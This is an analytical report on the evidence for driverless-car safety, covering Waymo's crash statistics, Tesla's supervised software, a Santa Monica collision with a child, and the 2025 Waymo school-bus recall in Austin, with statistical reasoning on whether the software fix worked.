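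Empty cars make the injury figures look better because nobody inside can get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants. But airbags also deploy in an empty Waymo, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. At the human rate in their data, there would have been about 1.1, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would give about six. If Waymo had three, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have that few about 15% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries.

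### Tesla and supervised driving

Less public data is available on Tesla's driver-assistance software. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports that Teslas using the software had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Opening a preliminary evaluation does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective, and the agency can close it or expand it into a deeper engineering analysis.

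Fifty-eight reports are enough to justify an investigation, but not to calculate a violation rate. That would also require the number of miles driven with the software on and the number of violations nobody reported. A driver who brakes in time to stop the car from running a red light may never report it, and a video posted by another driver may draw attention to a rare mistake.

Federal crash-reporting rules also differ between driver-assistance systems and fully automated ones. For a driver-assistance system, a company has to report deaths, hospital treatment, airbag deployments and collisions with vulnerable road users. It doesn't have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing or the damage exceeded $1,000. NHTSA says companies have sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as fully automated, and vice versa.

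Even identical reporting rules would not make supervised and driverless miles comparable, because a supervised car's crash rate depends on its driver as well. Consider two hypothetical systems:

| | Dangerous mistakes | Mistakes the driver fails to catch | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 1 per 100,000 miles | 2% | 1 per 5 million miles |
| Retrained network | 1 per million miles | 20% | 1 per 5 million miles |

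When human drivers supervise the software, crash rates can hide differences between networks. Suppose a retrained network makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes as the original, but its drivers have learned to trust it and pay less attention, so the crash rate is unchanged. Without drivers, the original network would crash every 100,000 miles and the retrained one every million. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising can wear down attention and that many drivers trust such systems too much. Drivers also choose when to switch the software on, so its miles may be easier than average.

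Researchers can compare the kinds of crash that fully automated cars have even when the companies publish no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports on automated driving systems. If intersection collisions make up a much smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human crashes, the fleet may be relatively good at intersections. But a company that had twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix, so this method cannot show which fleet is safer.

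### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

A counterfactual comparison estimates what would have happened if one thing had been different. Waymo has long used such estimates. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers, includes simulated collisions as well as real ones, because a safety driver who takes over may prevent a crash that the car would otherwise have had.

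In Santa Monica, the comparison replaced the car's response with the model driver's. It assumes that the driver would have been in the same place at the same speed, that the child would have moved in the same way, and that the model's reaction time is right for an attentive person. If both brake at 7 metres per second every second, a reaction only 0.3 seconds slower accounts for the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph. But that difference matters to the child, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph.

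The assumption about speed is more important. Over a given distance, braking at a constant rate takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. The Waymo car's braking took off at least $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, so with the same reaction time and braking, it would have stopped before reaching the child from any speed up to

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

It would have had slightly more room than this, because a slower car covers less ground before it starts to brake. The model driver would also have stopped in time from 9.6 mph. A person who saw children, a school and a double-parked SUV might well have slowed to that speed before anyone ran out. The comparison suggests that Waymo's car reacted faster than an attentive person would have, but it can't show that a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph. Waymo's newer ReD model, which can slow down in advance, would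 be better suited to this question.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car had driven cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of NHTSA, also opened an investigation. According to Teoh and colleagues, who cite the NTSB investigation, a nine-year-old was hit in a school zone and had minor injuries.

Engineers can also replay the collision with a retrained network, if they start the replay well before the child appears so that the network chooses its own speed.

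### Many software versions in one record

Waymo's crash rates combine every version of its software since driverless service began. The company says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that researchers commonly pool versions of other safety technology too. Pooling makes sense for judging the whole service but not a single release.

A drop in a fleet's crash rate from one year to the next doesn't necessarily mean that its software improved. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But those rates are based on 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, and chance alone would produce a drop that large about 12% of the time. The service also grew quickly in Los Angeles and began in Austin, so the cars were not driving the same mix of streets in both years.

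The effect of a single retraining is even harder to assess. Suppose Waymo retrains its network and halves the rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. Waymo has had seven such crashes in 271 million miles, or one in about 39 million. By the arithmetic used earlier for unnecessary braking, confirming the improvement would take about 760 million miles. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles from April through June 2026. At that pace, the test would last almost four years, and Waymo would have replaced the network many times before it ended. Developers can assess a retraining much sooner when it targets a violation that happens often and that a camera records each time.

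## The Waymo school-bus recall: a fix followed on the road

Passing a stopped school bus is a violation of this kind. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop sign, and stay stopped while children may be crossing. In Austin, Texas, the buses carry cameras that film anyone who drives past. The cameras kept filming after Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing stopped buses, so this case is one of the few public records of a fix being tested in ordinary traffic.

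### From Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front corner of the bus and turned left across its path, close to the children. It drove away along the other side of the bus, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

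In a statement that appears in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, and that the car had moved slowly and kept a safe distance from the children.

That month Waymo's engineers were also investigating a rise in cars passing stopped buses, and they found a different fault. Waymo described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing with NHTSA. The software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off while the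 bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This was a regression. Older versions had the same features for keeping out of the way, but Waymo says they did not behave this way. The first case Waymo knows of was also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The Atlanta car stopped before driving on, so these may be two separate events.

On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release. The first cars received it six days later, and the rest of the affected fleet had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus, and it makes other changes to how the cars behave around buses. Waymo says the fix passed validation but doesn't describe the tests.

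Austin's school district had counted 19 times that Waymo cars had passed its stopped school buses since the start of the school year. In one case, according to the district's letter in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* on 24 November whether it had fixed the problem and planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall recorded a completed repair.

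Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November, and reported no collisions. At least seven of Austin's 19 passes were not among them. Some of the rest may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause.

### Violations after the update

The district's camera system works much like a speed camera. A contractor filters the footage, the school district's police decide whether it shows a violation, and the vehicle's registered owner gets a citation by post.

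Five of the 19 passes came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about the update. They are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout had only just begun and the cars may still have had the old software. Later passes are harder to explain by old software. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports one on 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* adds four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

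The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it solved the problem. Waymo declined. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district also offered in early December to help with testing, and provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session. It called the session a joint effort to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", so the company apparently still saw recognising the lights as part of the problem.

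Recordings of seven kinds of bus could help a perception network that has trouble with certain lights, whether Waymo used them for training or testing. The recordings would be less useful for the fault in the recall report, which depended on how the system predicted other vehicles' movements while the car waited. They were also made in a parking lot, without the traffic that can hide a stop arm.

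The district official who arranged the session said that "another two or three violations" followed. These are weak evidence about whether the recordings were useful, because Waymo would have needed time to label the recordings, retrain and test a network, and release it.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The pass on 12 January 2026 is the best documented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it based on video.

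Just before eight on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on a wide street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives driverless cars information or advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

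The car had correctly stopped, and it would have broken no law if it had waited for the bus to leave. It passed the bus because the assistant made a mistake and the design let the car proceed after one wrong answer. The November update dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking another vehicle, so even if it worked perfectly, it might not have prevented this pass.

Even a small error rate among the assistants could matter. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 3,000 stopped school buses a week and ask for help with 300 of them. If assistants wrongly answer no in 1% of those cases, the cars will illegally pass three buses a week, however well the network drives. Retraining the network to recognise the lights better could reduce the number of questions. But a simulator that tests only the driving software would not show the assistants' mistakes. To measure those, testers would have to mix recorded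 scenes into the assistants' ordinary work and count the wrong answers.

Five human drivers passed the bus during the same stop, which supports Waymo's argument that people often break this law. According to Education Week (2026), the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and intends to issue safety recommendations. The board also cites a pass on 14 January involving a bus on a route for students with special needs.

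### Did the update help?

Fourteen of the first 19 dated passes in Austin happened before the rollout began on 5 November. The rate before the rollout was therefore roughly 1.3 a week if those passes were spread over the 11 weeks or so from the start of the school year, or 1.9 a week if they all came after the faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

There were roughly five and a half weeks of school from 17 November to 14 January. Without any improvement, the district would have expected about 7 more passes in that time at the lower rate and 10.5 at the higher one. News reports and the NTSB give dates for six. Even if nothing had improved, six or fewer would still occur by chance about 45% of the time at the lower rate and 10% at the higher one. This is weak evidence that the update helped, and the number of Waymo cars in Austin may have changed in the meantime.

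NHTSA was not satisfied either, and on 6 November 2026 it replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether the repair in an earlier recall was adequate. It does not mean the repair failed, but it can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, and it wanted to know what had caused them.

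The number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. If NHTSA counted the 14 early passes in Austin, at least 15 incidents must have come after the update to be the majority, but only six of those have public dates. The agency may have records from Waymo's own monitoring, or it may have counted a different set of incidents.

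A higher number of passes after the update than before it doesn't by itself show that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 14 passes in the two months before the update and 20 in the following year. Most would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 7 to about 1.7.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, chance is a very unlikely explanation. There were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. Even at one citation every two weeks, Waymo would have expected ten, and the probability of none at all would be

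$$e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$$

Something must have changed, but not necessarily the driving network. Waymo could have given its assistants new instructions or sent fewer cars past schools at bus times, or the districts could have issued fewer citations. Both statements could also be true if the November update left several causes in place and Waymo dealt with them by March.

### Four possible causes

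All of these passes would look alike in a list of violations, but they can begin in different parts of the system. Each part needs its own repair and its own test:

| Possible cause | Evidence | What a new test would need |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not recognise the lights or stop arm | Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta pass, and the session with seven buses | Many kinds of bus, seen from the side or partly hidden |
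| The car stops but does not wait long enough | The fault in the recall report | Scenarios that continue until the bus has left |
| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | The pass on 12 January | The assistants themselves, with the images they would receive |
| The tests leave out the situation | A faulty release reached the fleet in September | Past failures and new variations on them |

The last row is an inference, since Waymo has not said which tests the August release passed. The release had presumably been through the company's usual approval process, so either the tests missed the fault or the reviewers did not consider it serious enough to block the release. A test could easily miss the fault because the software often stopped for the bus and went wrong only while waiting. If a test scenario ended once the car had stopped, the software would have passed. Road tests in July and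 August would not have helped much either, because few school buses run in the summer.

Public documents do not show whether retraining caused the fault or was part of the fix. Waymo predicts other road users' behaviour with a neural network, so the August change to its prediction method may well have involved retraining, but it could also have been a change to the network's inputs or to ordinary code. The fix, as described, sounds like a change to the planner's priorities, which engineers could make by writing a rule or by training the planner on examples of cars that keep waiting.

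The recall provides a year of evidence from public roads, while the retraining experiments described earlier had little or none. But there is almost no information about what Waymo changed, whereas the researchers in those experiments reported what data they added and which weights they changed. The case shows that violations can continue after a company has correctly identified and repaired one of their causes, but it can't show that retraining works worse than other kinds of repair.

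### Passes, encounters and repeat offenders

Waymo and the school district disagree about how serious the problem was. Waymo points out that nobody was hurt and that its cars encounter thousands of school buses every week. Waymo's chief safety officer said he believed the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025).

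It is reassuring that none of the 24 passes ended in a collision, but 24 are too few to show that passing a stopped school bus is safe. By the rule for tests without failures, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 12% of such passes end in a collision. The true risk is probably far lower, since the cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians as they went by. Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, but that figure covers driving in general, and stopped school buses are a very small part of it.

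The district's police had issued more than 7,000 citations, of which 24, or about 0.3%, went to Waymo. But Travis Pickford, the assistant chief, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. He argued that human drivers learn from a citation and that Waymo's cars had not.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Most people seldom meet a stopped school bus, so a driver who has learned nothing may still not get a second citation. If a driver has a 2% chance of a citation during the rest of the semester, regardless of past citations, then 98% of cited drivers will avoid a second one without changing their behaviour.

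A whole fleet is also a poor comparison for a single driver. Suppose a company has 200 cars in a city, and each has the same 2% chance of a citation in a semester as a typical driver. The company can expect four citations, and it will get at least two about 91% of the time. It is still reasonable for the district to expect a fleet to improve faster than the public, because Waymo's cars run the same software and the company can change the behaviour of all of them after one citation, which nobody can do with separate drivers. But counting repeat citations is a bad way to measure whether the fleet has improved.

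A fairer measure is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of stopped buses the cars met. If there was one pass a week in Austin, the cars failed 1% of the time if they met 100 stopped buses a week there, and 0.1% of the time if they met 1,000. Waymo's figure of "thousands" can't be used for this calculation because it covers every city where the company operates, while the 24 passes come from one district with cameras. Dividing one by the other would make the failure rate look too low. The rate for human drivers can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how many stopped buses the drivers behind those 7,000 citations had met. Waymo's Safety Board looked at estimates of how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

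With the right records, checking this fix would be unusually quick. By the earlier calculation, testing an update that halves a failure rate takes enough driving for the old version to produce about 19.5 failures. If the old software failed at one stopped bus in 1,000, the test would need 19,500 encounters. At 3,000 a week, Waymo's fleet would reach that total in six and a half weeks, while testing a fix for a rare kind of crash would take years. Someone would have to review every encounter, including those in cities where the buses have no cameras.

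NHTSA asked for much of this in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter it sent to Waymo on 3 December. It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version the car was running in each incident. It also asked how the system detects stopped buses, when a remote assistant can tell a car to proceed, and what related changes Waymo had made since March 2020. The agency could use the answers to calculate a failure rate for each version and to separate the assistants' mistakes from the software's.
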